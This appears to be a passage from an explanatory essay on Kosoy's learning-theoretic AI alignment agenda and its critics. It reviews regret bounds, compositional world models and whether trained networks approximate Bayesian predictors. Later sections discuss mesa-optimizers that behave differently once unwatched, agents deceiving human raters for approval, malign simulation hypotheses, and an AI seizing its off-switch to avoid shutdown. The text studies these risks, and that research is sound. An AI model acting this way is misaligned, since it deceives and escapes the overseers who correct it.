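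One operation runs independent processes in parallel. The processes don't have to be synchronized, and the total reward is a weighted sum of their rewards. For example, a person who has to choose an exercise routine and research goals for the next month can mostly make the two choices separately.

The other operation stacks a fast process under a slow one. Someone planning a trip to Paris has to book a hotel, which involves navigating a website, which involves moving a finger to the right key. They can do all of this without yet thinking about the escalator at the airport.

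Suppose a workshop has a machine that can run at high or low speed each minute. Every few weeks its condition may change from good to worn, with a probability that depends on the proportion of time it ran at high speed. The planner begins with the fast process and works out which proportions are possible. Perhaps the motor has to cool down regularly, so the machine can spend at most 70 per cent of its time at high speed. The planner then turns to the slow process and treats the proportion as a single action, a number between 0 and 0.7. It finds the best number for a machine in good condition, then returns to the fast process to find a way of achieving it. This way, it never has to plan minute by minute for the whole life of the machine.

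In general, the planner computes the set of all long-run proportions of time that an agent could spend in each state taking each action. This set is a polytope, a flat-faced shape defined by linear inequalities, and standard methods find its best point for a linear reward in polynomial time. The possible long-run behaviours of the fast process serve as the actions of the slow one, and this can continue over many levels. Ten levels with ten states each give ten billion joint states, but if each level uses a single small process, the description consists of only ten small tables. Under some conditions on the rewards, finding the best policy takes time polynomial in the length of the description, so the language meets the third requirement for the worlds it can express.

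It also gives instrumental values a precise meaning. The speed of the workshop's machine is not an end in itself. The slow process sets a goal for the fast one, which can pursue that goal without reference to why it matters.

There is no regret bound yet for an agent that must learn which of these worlds it is in, with or without a limit on computing time. The language also doesn't cover how an agent would recognise the states from what it observes. Kosoy lists more operations and an infra-Bayesian version as further work. More operations seem urgently needed, because parts placed side by side must not affect each other, so two cars that meet at a junction would have to count as one part. The time scales must also be far enough apart for the slow process to respond to long-run averages. In a later review of the agenda, Kosoy mentioned an unpublished draft on the language by junior researchers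 in a mentoring programme, which they hoped to complete during 2025.

### String machines

String machines can describe a much wider range of processes, but less is known about planning with them. A string machine is a diagram of boxes connected by wires. Each box is a transducer, which reads its input piece by piece, changes its internal state as it reads, and produces output for other boxes to read.

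To check the hypothesis that a text in a 26-letter alphabet repeats every ten letters, a single automaton (a machine with a finite number of states) would have to store the first ten letters, which takes 26¹⁰ states, or about 141 trillion. Ten small automata can divide the work. The first checks that letters 1, 11, 21 and so on are all the same, the second does this for letters 2, 12, 22 and so on, and the rest follow the same pattern. Each has to store only one letter and the current position in the cycle, which takes about 270 states, so the ten together need fewer than 3,000. They form a chain in which each automaton passes on the text if its test succeeds and an error mark if it fails.

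A box called a meta-vertex, which runs diagrams that other boxes have built, makes the language more powerful. Without it, boxes with finitely many states can't check whether two texts of arbitrary length are identical. To compare them using a meta-vertex, a transducer can turn the first text into a chain of boxes, one for each letter. Each box checks that its input begins with the right letter and removes that letter. The meta-vertex feeds the second text into the chain, and a last box checks that nothing is left over.

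Diagrams can build diagrams that build further diagrams. If the number of levels is unlimited, string machines can simulate any computer program, and the language becomes as unmanageable as AIXI's. A designer can cap the number of levels, which is a more natural restriction than a time limit because it limits the structure of the description.

A cap on levels does not by itself keep the running time reasonable. If each box in a chain doubles the length of what it receives, thirty boxes make it about a billion times longer. Cataltepe and Kosoy therefore assign a size to everything that passes along the wires and require that the size of a box's output grow at most linearly with the sizes of its inputs. They prove that the total size of the inputs that the boxes process stays polynomial in the number of boxes if no box multiplies the size of its input by more than a fixed factor, none adds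 more than a fixed amount, and the number of boxes that multiply at all grows only logarithmically with the total number of boxes. For example, a chain of a thousand boxes may contain about ten that double the length of a text, and these make it about a thousand times longer. The running time is then also polynomial if each box takes time proportional to the size of what it handles.

These results cover only deterministic machines, mostly ones with finitely many states, although Kosoy has sketched a probabilistic version. A more serious gap concerns the meta-vertex. As the forum version of *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* points out, the length of a machine's description doesn't limit its running time if the machine builds other machines and then runs them, and this ability is what makes the language so expressive. No algorithm yet finds good policies for worlds described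 in this way or learns such worlds from experience. Cataltepe and Kosoy have made it possible to say when a hypothesis takes little compute to run, which is necessary for the third requirement but far from enough to meet it.

### Infra-Bayesian logic

The third candidate is infra-Bayesian logic. In ordinary logic, a predicate such as "is a prime number" corresponds to the set of things it is true of. Infra-Bayesian logic replaces this set with an infradistribution, a generalisation of a credal set, so a formula can combine definite statements with uncertainty. The logic suits infra-Bayesian MDPs because the main ingredient of such a model is a rule that maps a state and an action to a set of possible probability distributions over the next state.

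This logic is the least developed of the three. The preferred version is higher-order, meaning it can also make statements about predicates, but technical difficulties have prevented a full definition of what its formulas mean. A simpler first-order version has a complete definition but seems less natural for describing environments. Kosoy saw hints that the most basic version, which only combines whole statements with words like "and" and "or", might be easier to compute with than its classical counterpart, where deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete. That would be a surprising advantage. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index lists one article devoted to the logic, from July 2023.

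Researchers outside Kosoy's group have also worked on the mathematics of composition. In *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu (2025) model tasks as MDPs and use category theory, an abstract theory of how things combine, to study how larger tasks can be built from smaller ones. Their stated aim is to make task specifications modular, interpretable and safe, so the work is related to Kosoy's problem but isn't an attempt to solve it.

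### A first result on learning from partial descriptions

In the review of the agenda, Kosoy called the search for a frugal language "still very much open" but reported preliminary results, which appeared in June 2025 as *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy 2025). The paper studies hypotheses that only narrow down what can happen. For example, physics and a car's design limit where it can be a moment from now, but they don't determine what the driver will do. The rules of a programming language allow only certain symbols at each point in a file, and they are much simpler than a model of what the programmer is trying to write. Even when exact probabilities exist, they may be much harder to compute or learn than the list of possible outcomes.

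A hypothesis h in this setting assigns a set h(x) of permitted outcomes to every situation x. The learner also predicts a set, α. If the outcome is y and the true hypothesis is h*, the prediction counts as correct when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if its set leaves out what actually happens, and an underconfidence mistake if its set includes something the true hypothesis forbids, so it can't avoid mistakes by predicting that anything might happen. It doesn't need to learn all of h*(x), which might be impossible because the driver may never do some of the things the car allows.

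Kosoy proves that, for every hypothesis class, the number of mistakes the best learner makes over N rounds is either bounded, grows as √N, or grows in proportion to N, up to logarithmic factors. The √N case does not occur in ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis gives a single answer.

Ambiguity can greatly increase the number of mistakes a learner makes. When every hypothesis gives a single answer to each question, a learner with 1,024 hypotheses needs to make at most 10 mistakes, because it can arrange for each mistake to rule out at least half of the hypotheses that remain. Now suppose there are 1,024 questions, and each hypothesis says that a different question always has the answer 1, while all the others may have the answer 0 or 1. If the learner guesses that a question is the one with the fixed answer and then sees a 0, it rules out only one hypothesis, so in the worst case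 it makes 1,023 mistakes. This would make learning with a rich prior impractical, because there can be 2ⁿ hypotheses with descriptions of n bits.

The bound that grows as √N avoids this problem. Its coefficient depends on two measures of the class. For a finite class, one is at most the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, and the other is at most the number of possible outcomes. The learner may keep making mistakes, though at an ever lower rate, and in exchange the bound does not grow rapidly with the size of the class. A frugal prior needs this kind of dependence. But the theorem bounds mistakes rather than computing time, and its learner only makes predictions, so it has no actions to plan.

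### Metacognitive agents

A frugal prior would not solve the problem of traps, because approximating the Bayesian ideal is NP-hard when mistakes can be irreversible. Kosoy's main proposal for this problem is an agent that can also experiment on computations.

A metacognitive agent has the usual actions and observations, plus an internal interface for running programs and seeing their outputs. Suppose an agent comes to a bridge that may be too weak to hold it. It can't safely find out by crossing, but it may know a good deal about the materials and the load without having worked out whether the bridge will hold. It can run a calculation, and if the first method is too slow or gives nonsense, it can try another. Running a program is nearly always harmless, so the agent can use trial and error on its computer even when doing so in the outside world would be fatal. (Kosoy's ideas for the exceptions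 came up in connection with superimitation.) If the agent survives long enough, it can learn most of what it needs to know about computations and use this to approximate the Bayesian ideal in the outside world.

The agent therefore needs beliefs about what programs will output. No program can work out every other program's output, so no computable hypothesis can fully describe these outputs. This makes the setting nonrealizable, which calls for infra-Bayesian methods. Because the agent can be uncertain about what programs output, its hypotheses about the outside world can be very simple. For example, "The world behaves like program P" is short and exact even if P is too slow to run. Even AIXI's prior can be described briefly in this way, and the agent can learn shortcuts instead of computing with the prior directly. It could also learn which learning methods work well and improve its own,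 which Kosoy sees as a step towards a theory of self-improvement.

Scott Garrabrant's theory of logical induction already describes how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, but Kosoy wants more. The theory guarantees the quality of beliefs, not success in reaching goals, and only in the limit of unlimited time. Its algorithm also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, whereas a metacognitive agent should choose for itself which programs are worth running.

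One starting point is the existing theory of learning automata. An algorithm can learn an unknown automaton with a number of queries polynomial in its number of states if it can make two kinds of query: what the automaton does with a given input, and whether a proposed copy is correct, with a counterexample if it isn't. A metacognitive agent could answer the first kind by running a program. For the second, it could keep using its current guess until a prediction fails, and the failure would be the counterexample. The number of states is again the obstacle, because Kosoy would like the number of queries to depend instead on the length of the automaton's description as a string machine, and no such result exists yet.

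However, thinking can't replace missing evidence. In the earlier example, where A and B swap roles between two environments, an agent that considers both environments equally likely could compute forever and still have no reason to prefer A. Learning also can't get around NP-hardness in general. A metacognitive agent that runs in polynomial time is still a polynomial-time algorithm, so unless P = NP, it fails on some planning problems. The proposal can succeed only if the calculations that matter in practice have patterns that an agent can learn. That seems plausible, since people plan around mortal dangers all the time, but it is an assumption about the world, and any theorem would have to include it.

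*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also suggests two more modest approaches to traps. First, an agent could start by exploring actions it knows to be safe and learn from them that some other actions are safe too. The guarantee would then compare the agent only with policies it could have discovered to be safe, and with a rich prior even these discoveries would be approximate. Second, theorists could ask what fraction of the ideal improvement over some default policy is achievable in polynomial time, as they do for many other NP-hard problems. This second approach might fail if planning with traps is much harder than NP, which Kosoy left open.

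In the later review, Kosoy wrote that metacognitive agents seemed increasingly important but had yet to be analyzed in depth. So far the work on them consists of short sketches and a recorded talk, with no result comparable to the theorem for delegative reinforcement learning.

### From theory to a working system

*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated project description by Kosoy, lists the three current priorities of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). The first is a compositional theory of learning, which would explain how algorithms can exploit structure in the world to reduce the data and computing time they need, in some cases exponentially. This theory might explain the success of deep learning, or lead to different algorithms that are just as good and have strong guarantees. The second priority is metacognitive agents, and the third is the theory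 of several agents learning about one another, where infra-Bayesianism may avoid the problem that each agent's strategy falls outside the other's hypothesis class.

All of this belongs to the first stage of Kosoy's plan, which is to develop the general theory of agents until it has fairly good answers to the faults of AIXI. Physicalist superimitation would mostly come later and pass through three kinds of model:

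- The informal model takes its ideas from mathematics but is not fully rigorous. This was the situation in 2023.
- A toy model would be rigorous but rest on wildly unrealistic assumptions. Researchers would study whether it is aligned and gradually make it more realistic, for example by tightening the limits on computing time.
- A semi-realistic model would be one that people could conceivably build in a utopian scenario. Kosoy's example is a world in which all research on AI capabilities has stopped and there are 100 years to get the AI going.

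Some of the assumptions would be about things outside computer science, such as how human brains work, and other researchers would have to investigate those. Then engineers would build the real system.

Kosoy leaves open what form that system would take. At one extreme, engineers would implement an algorithm with formal guarantees and formally verify that they hold for the production code. At the other, the algorithm would be only loosely based on the theory, and its designers would use what they had learned from the theory to argue convincingly that the differences don't matter. Whether the system looks much like deep learning depends mainly on the results of the search for a frugal prior.

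This makes the plan considerably easier to defend against the objection that nobody will ever run the ideal algorithm, since nobody may need to. Kosoy compares the value of theory to that of concepts like heat, work and temperature, which improve an engine designer's reasoning even without an exact calculation. But the defense is easier only because the loose version guarantees less. The theorem applies directly to a verified program, whereas a loosely related program depends on an informal argument about which features of the model matter for alignment. Kosoy expects to learn which features these are during the semi-realistic stage, so the argument cannot be checked yet.

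Kosoy was fairly optimistic in 2023 that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time. No obstacle had yet cast doubt on the whole agenda, though most of the work remained. The results since then fit this assessment. They include conditions under which string machines run in polynomial time and a theorem about learning from partial descriptions, but no language has yet met all four requirements.

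## The view that trained networks may already be such algorithms

Engineers may already have a frugal universal prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this plausible and gives transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, as the example. If this is right, an efficient algorithm already exists, but researchers still need a theory that identifies the prior and explains how fast the networks learn.

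Kosoy defended a version of this view in an exchange with Byrnes, who doubted that future AIs would be even roughly Bayesian. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a network, keeps no list of hypotheses and does not look Bayesian at all. Byrnes suggested that the Bayesian agent might serve only as a benchmark for other algorithms. Kosoy made the stronger claim that any algorithm that deserves to be called reinforcement learning must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior. Kosoy thought deep reinforcement learning has such bounds too, but theorists can't yet describe the prior or the rate. One lead was a result by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that three-layer networks trained on a fixed dataset can learn everything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth units can express.

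The claim that trained networks have low regret under a "natural" prior has little content until someone describes that prior without reference to what the network does. Any behaviour has low regret under a prior that contains only worlds where that behaviour is optimal, just as any behaviour is perfect for some goal.

Kosoy gives two reasons for not making this a priority. Mainstream academics already work on the theory of deep learning, and a breakthrough there could make AI much more capable without making it safer. Kosoy admits that the second worry may apply to other parts of the agenda, and thinks alignment researchers can reasonably join in if they are well placed to contribute and disciplined enough to withhold dangerous results.

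### How training can produce a Bayesian predictor

Suppose a designer trains a network on flips of millions of coins, where each coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The designer flips each coin a hundred times, and the network learns to predict each flip from that coin's earlier flips. The training penalty is the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. The forecast with the lowest average loss is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2), the Bayesian rule from Gelb's example. A network that reaches the lowest loss must compute this rule, although nobody programmed it in. After training, its forecasts still adapt to each new coin even though its weights stay fixed.

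Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, describe the general case. If each training sequence comes from an environment ν, drawn with probability w(ν), the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian mixture

ξ(x) = sum over ν of w(ν) · ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability that ν produces the sequence x. The prior is simply the frequency of each environment in the training data. In any environment μ, the total expected squared error of this predictor is at most of the order of log(1/w(μ)), however long the sequence. For an environment that supplies one in a million training sequences, log(1/w(μ)) is only about 20 bits.

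The view is computationally attractive because an exact Bayesian would consider every environment at every step, whereas a network does most of its computation once, during training, and then needs only a fixed amount per prediction.

### Networks trained on random programs

If the training sequences are the outputs of random programs, the best predictor is Solomonoff induction, the predictive half of AIXI. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate it with trained networks. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and recorded up to 256 symbols of output. They then trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network (which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal memory), each in three sizes, for 500,000 steps with 128 sequences per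 step.

Nobody can compute Solomonoff induction's predictions, so the researchers compared the networks' loss with an upper bound on Solomonoff induction's loss. They calculated the bound from a shortened version of the program that generated each sequence. All the networks beat it without seeing the programs. But the bound is loose, because it counts only one of the many programs that Solomonoff induction adds up for each sequence, so a network can beat it and still predict worse than Solomonoff induction.

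In a second experiment, the data were bits whose probabilities depended on the last few bits, with the number of relevant bits varying from case to case. An algorithm called context tree weighting makes the Bayes-optimal predictions for such sources, which gave the experiment an exact standard. On 6,000 test sequences, the largest transformer matched it. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce something very close to a Bayesian mixture over a large class of sources.

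The evidence that trained networks learn anything universal is weaker. Transformers trained on random programs became only slightly more accurate on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They failed on test sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, while LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, did better. The transformers' failure weakens the case for this view because regret bounds concern performance over long horizons. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks imitate Solomonoff's universality.

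These networks had to predict but not to plan. The target was not a frugal prior either, because capping the length and running time of programs doesn't make the worlds they describe easy to plan in.

### Where the preference for simplicity comes from

A network could get an Occam-like prior from its training data or from its architecture and training method. Most of the experiments bear on the first possibility.

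Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on a mixture of two kinds of random sequence. In the simple kind, the next symbol depends only on the last symbol, and in the complex kind, it depends on the last three. Every simple process is a special case of the complex kind, so a simple sequence fits both descriptions. The trained transformer nevertheless used counts of pairs for the simple sequences and counts of four-symbol strings for the complex ones.

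Bayes' rule explains this. With three symbols, a simple process has 6 free probabilities and a complex one has 54. The complex class spreads its probability over many more possible sequences, so it gives less to any sequence that the simple class predicts well. Deora and colleagues found the same preference in linear regression and in sequences from random grammars. They also gave GPT-4 examples that fitted two rules, copying the first bit and taking the majority of three others, and it consistently followed the simpler rule.

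However, the main experiment set the prior by giving both kinds of sequence equal weight in the training data. The result shows that a transformer can learn to apply Bayes' rule, including the complexity penalty that follows from it, but not that transformers have an Occam prior of their own. The GPT-4 test is more suggestive because nobody designed that model's training data for the purpose, but it is a single case study.

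Work on compression also suggests that the training data matter a lot. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 165-gigabyte datasets of raw bytes from text, images or audio. The models could learn to predict several types of data well but generally transferred poorly to types they had not seen. A predictor with a universal prior would adapt quickly to any of these types. The researchers note that large foundation models transfer better, so scale may improve transfer.

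*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the more basic objection that low prediction loss does not prove that a model weights programs by their length. For example, a short program generates the digits of π, but they look random to a method that counts frequencies. The objection is sound against equating language models with Solomonoff induction. It is weaker against Kosoy's suggestion, because a frugal prior has to leave out the many short programs that no feasible algorithm can learn or plan with anyway.

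As for the network itself, the clearest theoretical result concerns weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers, which apply the same block again and again and can therefore run any program. If every weight has to be −1, 0 or 1, the size of a network is just its number of non-zero weights. Musat proves that the smallest network that computes a function f has about

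K(f) / log₂ K(f)

non-zero weights, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. The logarithm appears because the position of a weight in a large table carries information too. For a program of a million bits the formula gives about 50,000 weights, though it is accurate only in the limit of very long programs. It follows that, with the right amount of weight decay, the best possible solution to the training problem compresses the data almost as well as the best hypothesis under Solomonoff's prior.

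But training doesn't generally find the best solution, and in this setting no algorithm always could, because always finding the smallest network would give a good estimate of K, which no program can do. K also ignores running time, so the theorem connects weight decay to a prior like AIXI's, which is universal but far from frugal. If trained networks are frugal, the reason must be something the theorem leaves out, such as a limited number of loops or the path that training takes. Musat also found that if one draws the weights of ever larger networks independently at random, either almost none of the networks are small or almost all of them never produce any output. So the match between small weights and short programs does not readily extend from the best network to a whole prior.

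### Singular learning theory as a bridge

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, studies Bayesian learning in models where many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are like this. The central quantity is the evidence Zₙ, the probability that the model gives to n data points when one averages over all parameter settings according to the prior. Under certain conditions,

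−log Zₙ = n·Lₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

Lₙ is the average loss at the best parameter setting. The learning coefficient λ measures the model's effective complexity, and the whole number m adds a smaller correction. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters.

For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, that affect its predictions only through their product. If the true product is zero, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 fits perfectly. This model has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas an ordinary model with two parameters has λ = 1 and m = 1. With a million data points, the complexity terms come to about 4.3 for the redundant model and 13.8 for the ordinary one. The redundant model counts as simpler because more of its parameter space fits the data.

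Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this kind of simplicity with program length. They construct a single program that makes nearly the same predictions as the Bayesian model. It starts with the whole parameter space, picks smaller and smaller cells at random as it goes along, and generates each data point from the centre of the current cell. The cells shrink so fast that the error in the log-probability of data point t is at most 1/t². All these errors together never exceed about 1.65, so the program's probability for any data stays within a factor of 5.2 of Zₙ. Solomonoff's mixture M includes this program, and therefore

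−log M(data) ≤ n·Lₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The bounded term includes the length of the model's description.

This result shows that Solomonoff induction does about as well as a Bayesian neural network or better. The claim about trained networks needs the converse, that the network does about as well as Solomonoff induction. The result also assumes independent data points and exact averaging over all parameter settings, whereas normal training produces only one setting.

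Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study whether Bayesian learning depends only on what a model predicts. They place Turing machines in a continuous space of noisy machines and show that the geometry around two algorithms can differ even when they make the same predictions, so Bayesian learning can favour one over the other. This could matter for safety because two networks might give the same outputs on every test and still work differently inside. Nobody has shown that the favoured algorithm would be the safer one.

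### What a regret bound for a trained network would promise

Suppose someone proves a regret bound for a real training method. The bound would most directly guarantee good average performance under some prior. How much this helps in a particular world depends on that world's weight in the prior.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, identified imperfect training as an open problem for the Bayesian account, and Li and Teng partly solve it. If a network's expected log-loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the minimum, its extra squared error averages at most about 0.7η over the training environments. But in a single environment with weight w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w.

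Suppose η is 0.01 and one opening string occurs in a millionth of the training sequences. If the ideal predictor were changed to guess at random for 10,000 symbols after this opening, its expected loss would rise by at most 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 bits, which is within the tolerance. But in a world where every sequence starts with this opening, the changed predictor would be useless for 10,000 symbols. Kosoy's complaint about AIXI's average-case guarantee therefore applies here too.

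A bound relative to a prior also doesn't make the prior safe. Success might even make this problem worse: a network that really had learned something like Solomonoff's prior could take the simulation hypothesis as seriously as AIXI does. (Whether training produces harmful agents inside a network is a closely related question.)

The experiments described here don't test irreversible actions. They involve only prediction, where a mistake never prevents the learner from doing well later. For a source with a shortest description of 1,000 bits, the classical bound on Solomonoff's total squared error is about 693. That much error may be tolerable in forecasting, but not in a task like crossing weak bridges, where one mistake can be fatal. Designers could train an agent in simulated worlds where dying only reduces its reward, and it might well learn to be cautious. The guarantee would then depend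 on how closely the simulated traps resemble the real ones. Planning with traps is also NP-hard, and this limits networks as much as any other feasible algorithm.

Finally, the bound would guarantee performance only on the reward as given, even if that reward is faulty. If the reward is human raters' approval, for example, an agent with no regret will deceive the raters whenever deception earns the most approval.

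### Guiding and certifying training

If this view is right, it largely settles whether an efficient algorithm can exist, and the alignment overhead might be small because the aligned system would be a trained network too. The remaining question is whether theorists can say enough about the network. They would tell engineers how to train it, or check the result, instead of designing a replacement for training. This role is close to the looser end of Kosoy's staged plan.

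Li and Teng give an example of guidance for designers. If a fraction λ of the training data is devoted to an important family of tasks (λ here is not the learning coefficient), the extra error on that family is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. Raising its share from one in a million to one in a hundred reduces the second term by a factor of 10,000, if the network trains as well on the new mixture. But designers must know which family to add, so this method shares the main weakness of ordinary testing.

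Researchers also use a local version of the learning coefficient to measure how simple a trained model is, which might help them to compare networks that behave alike. For a certificate in the stricter sense, Musat derives a bound that applies to whatever looped network training actually produces, even if it is not the smallest one. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, suppose the network has W non-zero weights, fits n independent training examples perfectly and always halts. With probability at least 1 − ε, its error rate on new examples is then below

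(W log₂ W + C·W − ln ε) / n,

where C is an unspecified constant. For a billion non-zero weights, the first term alone is about 30 billion, so the bound is empty unless there are more than 30 billion independent examples. Even then, it covers only new examples from the same source as the training data.

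## The view that a practical version would lose the guarantee

Sceptics mostly accept Kosoy's theorems, but doubt that anything similar will hold for a program fast enough to use. Paul Christiano put this doubt most precisely in 2021, in comments on a proposal by Michael Cohen and colleagues for an AI that imitates a human safely. He worried that the proposal's proof relies on a step that an efficient program would leave out.

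### Asking for help when models disagree

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen and colleagues consider an AI that watches a human and then acts in the human's place. Ideally, events unfold much as they would have with the human in charge. The AI weighs many models of how the human picks actions. A malign model could predict a harmful action at a critical moment, and the AI would then take that action. To prevent this, the AI asks the human for help whenever plausible models assign different probabilities to the human's actions.

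Suppose two models are plausible. One gives the human a 90 per cent chance of choosing action A and a 10 per cent chance of choosing B, and the other gives 60 and 40 per cent. The AI takes each action only with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, so it chooses A 60 per cent and B 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining 30 per cent of cases, it lets the human decide. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the AI never chooses an action on its own more often than the human would. A malign model can still make the AI defer to the human more often, but the human's choices then count as evidence against that model whenever its predictions are wrong.

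The number of questions the AI asks depends on the prior. Let δ be the weight of the true model and ε the total weight of the malign ones. The AI has to take seriously any model that weighs as much as the true one, and at most ε/δ malign models can weigh that much. If the human always does the same thing in the same situation, each question on which these models are wrong eliminates at least one of them, so they can cause at most about ε/δ questions. Christiano accepted this bound for an exact Bayesian learner. For a human whose behaviour is partly random, he expected something like (ε/δ)², because a malign model could then do damage through many small shifts in probability.

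The bound is useful only if the ratio is small. Christiano saw a significant chance that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, because the simulation hypothesis has a short bridge rule. At 2¹⁰⁰, the bound would allow about 10³⁰ questions.

Kosoy agreed that this was a problem and sketched a prior that might remove it. The laws of physics would still come from a simplicity prior, but the bridge rule would come from a large, randomly wired automaton. A complicated bridge rule would then barely lower a hypothesis's probability, so simulators would gain little by having a simple one. Christiano saw a possible loophole, in which the "physics" is a tiny program that runs all possible programs in turn and the bridge rule picks out whichever one the simulators like. Kosoy replied that this would make a hypothesis much less likely. To pick out a program of n bits, the bridge rule needs a particular automaton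 with about n states, and a random automaton with m states contains it with a probability of about m⁻ⁿ. For m = 1,000 and n = 10, this is 10⁻³⁰, whereas a simplicity prior gives a ten-bit program a weight of about 10⁻³.

This reply seems good, but Christiano still worried that simulators might exploit some other flaw in any prior that people write by hand, and preferred to aim for a learner that notices whatever the simulators would notice. Neither Christiano nor Kosoy had a theorem, but Kosoy thought most flaws were harmless, because a bias in the prior would favour simulators who evolved in universes that fit the bias, and they would mostly target other universes of that kind rather than ours.

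### Running one hypothesis instead of many

Computing time would be a problem even with a perfect prior. Training searches for one good neural network, which Christiano compared to searching for the single most probable hypothesis. More generally, he expected efficient algorithms to run just one hypothesis most of the time. The imitation proposal needs to run the plausible hypotheses side by side, so the ratio ε/δ also multiplies the computation needed to run the AI. If the ratio is 1,000, a competitor who leaves out the check can run a thousand AIs with the same amount of computation.

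Without the check, the AI has only one model, so it can never notice a disagreement between models and will never ask for help at the critical moment. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to a program without the check.

The one model that training finds might itself be an agent. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, made this worry prominent under the name mesa-optimization. Such a model might score well in training because a good score serves its own goal, then behave differently once it has more freedom. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski credited the paper with semi-formal definitions of the important terms, but complained that most work on the subject was still informal and had led to misconceptions.

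Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm need not run every hypothesis and can probably consider several plausible ones. The simulation hypothesis seems to show that this is feasible, because the simulators have to think about both their own world and the one they are attacking, and the hypothesis is dangerous only if an efficient program can do this. Christiano was not reassured, because simulators need to think about only a short list of worlds, which they may arrive at by deduction, while a learner has to search a space broad enough to contain the truth.

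Kosoy then suggested that the learner can miss some hypotheses as long as it finds the true one. It might be possible to prove that a learner that finds the simulators' hypothesis also finds any hypothesis the simulators are considering, which would include the true one. Kosoy had no proof of this but found it plausible.

There were also some practical ideas, though Kosoy admitted to being nowhere near a solution. One was to train a population of networks from different random starting points and see where they disagree. Another commenter objected that networks from the same training process tend to behave very similarly, so they might all make the same harmful prediction. A second idea was to train, for each prediction, a rival network that makes the opposite prediction. If the rival is almost as easy to train and its weights are about as small, the data don't determine which prediction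 is right, and the AI should ask. The objection doesn't apply here, because the rival is trained to disagree, but this method needs an extra training run for each prediction, which is the kind of overhead that worried Christiano.

Christiano also asked whether it is safe for an AI to stop and wait for a human, since many aligned systems might stop at the same time. Kosoy replied by proposing to start with a single AI project, which would work out how to organise a world with many such systems.

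Critics disagree about whether approximation causes the problem. One participant in the discussion thought that error bounds exclude harmful learned agents and that neural networks are dangerous because they lack such bounds, so better learning algorithms would solve the problem. A commenter on Demski's prospectus went further and wanted to reserve the term "inner alignment problem" for the manipulation of an imperfect search inside the AI. In the commenter's view, if designers ask a perfect predictor what a villain will do, and the correct answer lets the villain influence them, their mistake was asking the question. But Christiano's figure of 2¹⁰⁰ applies to an exact Bayesian learner. If the figure is right, even the ideal version lacks a useful guarantee, so a practical version has less to lose.

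### Byrnes on learning that has goals

Steven Byrnes, who assessed Kosoy's approach in 2021, has nearly the opposite view of the exact version. A program that keeps a list of hypotheses and adjusts a number for each one doesn't seem to be trying to do anything, so Byrnes doesn't think it could contain an inner agent with the wrong goals, but suspects that it can't come close to human ability in the ways that matter.

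In timeline-driven learning, the AI has to predict how the user's next steps will turn out. If the user is writing an essay about AI alignment and is about to type a new idea, the AI can judge that idea better than the user only if it has already thought of it and worked through its consequences. Byrnes argues that inventing concepts has a lot in common with trying to win a video game. The learner has to try out thoughts and get a reward for the ones that improve its understanding, as people do when they lie in bed and puzzle over something. Byrnes calls this "RL-on-thoughts" (RL is reinforcement learning) and considers it dangerous by default. An AI trying to understand a subject could work out that it will learn more if nobody can switch it off, and then plan to take control of the switch.

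In Kosoy's framework, the regret bound rules out seizing the switch because doing so would score badly on the objective. Byrnes could not identify a particular flaw in this argument but found it too easy, given how hard it seems to prove that any actual capable algorithm will let people correct it. Byrnes argues that if a class of algorithms tends to produce inner agents with their own goals, nobody will be able to prove a regret bound for it without dealing with those agents directly.

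Byrnes applies the same reasoning to ontological crises, in which an AI's picture of the world changes so much that its old goals no longer clearly refer to anything. An AI that cares about people might learn chemistry and find only atoms in its new model. If an AI needs a special mechanism to keep this from ruining its performance, then only algorithms with that mechanism have low regret, and any proof of low regret has to involve it. Existing regret proofs look like ordinary statistics and don't involve such mechanisms. Byrnes expects that proofs for highly capable algorithms, if anyone finds them, will be full of them.

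This is more a prediction about where the hard work will be than an objection to regret bounds. If a bound holds for an algorithm, it holds whatever goes on inside the algorithm. Byrnes disputes that researchers can develop a simple kind of learner, prove its bound, and expect the same kind of proof to work for a much more capable one. Byrnes thinks that building a good prior, one that includes useful concepts no human has thought of, might be almost as hard as the whole problem of safe AI.

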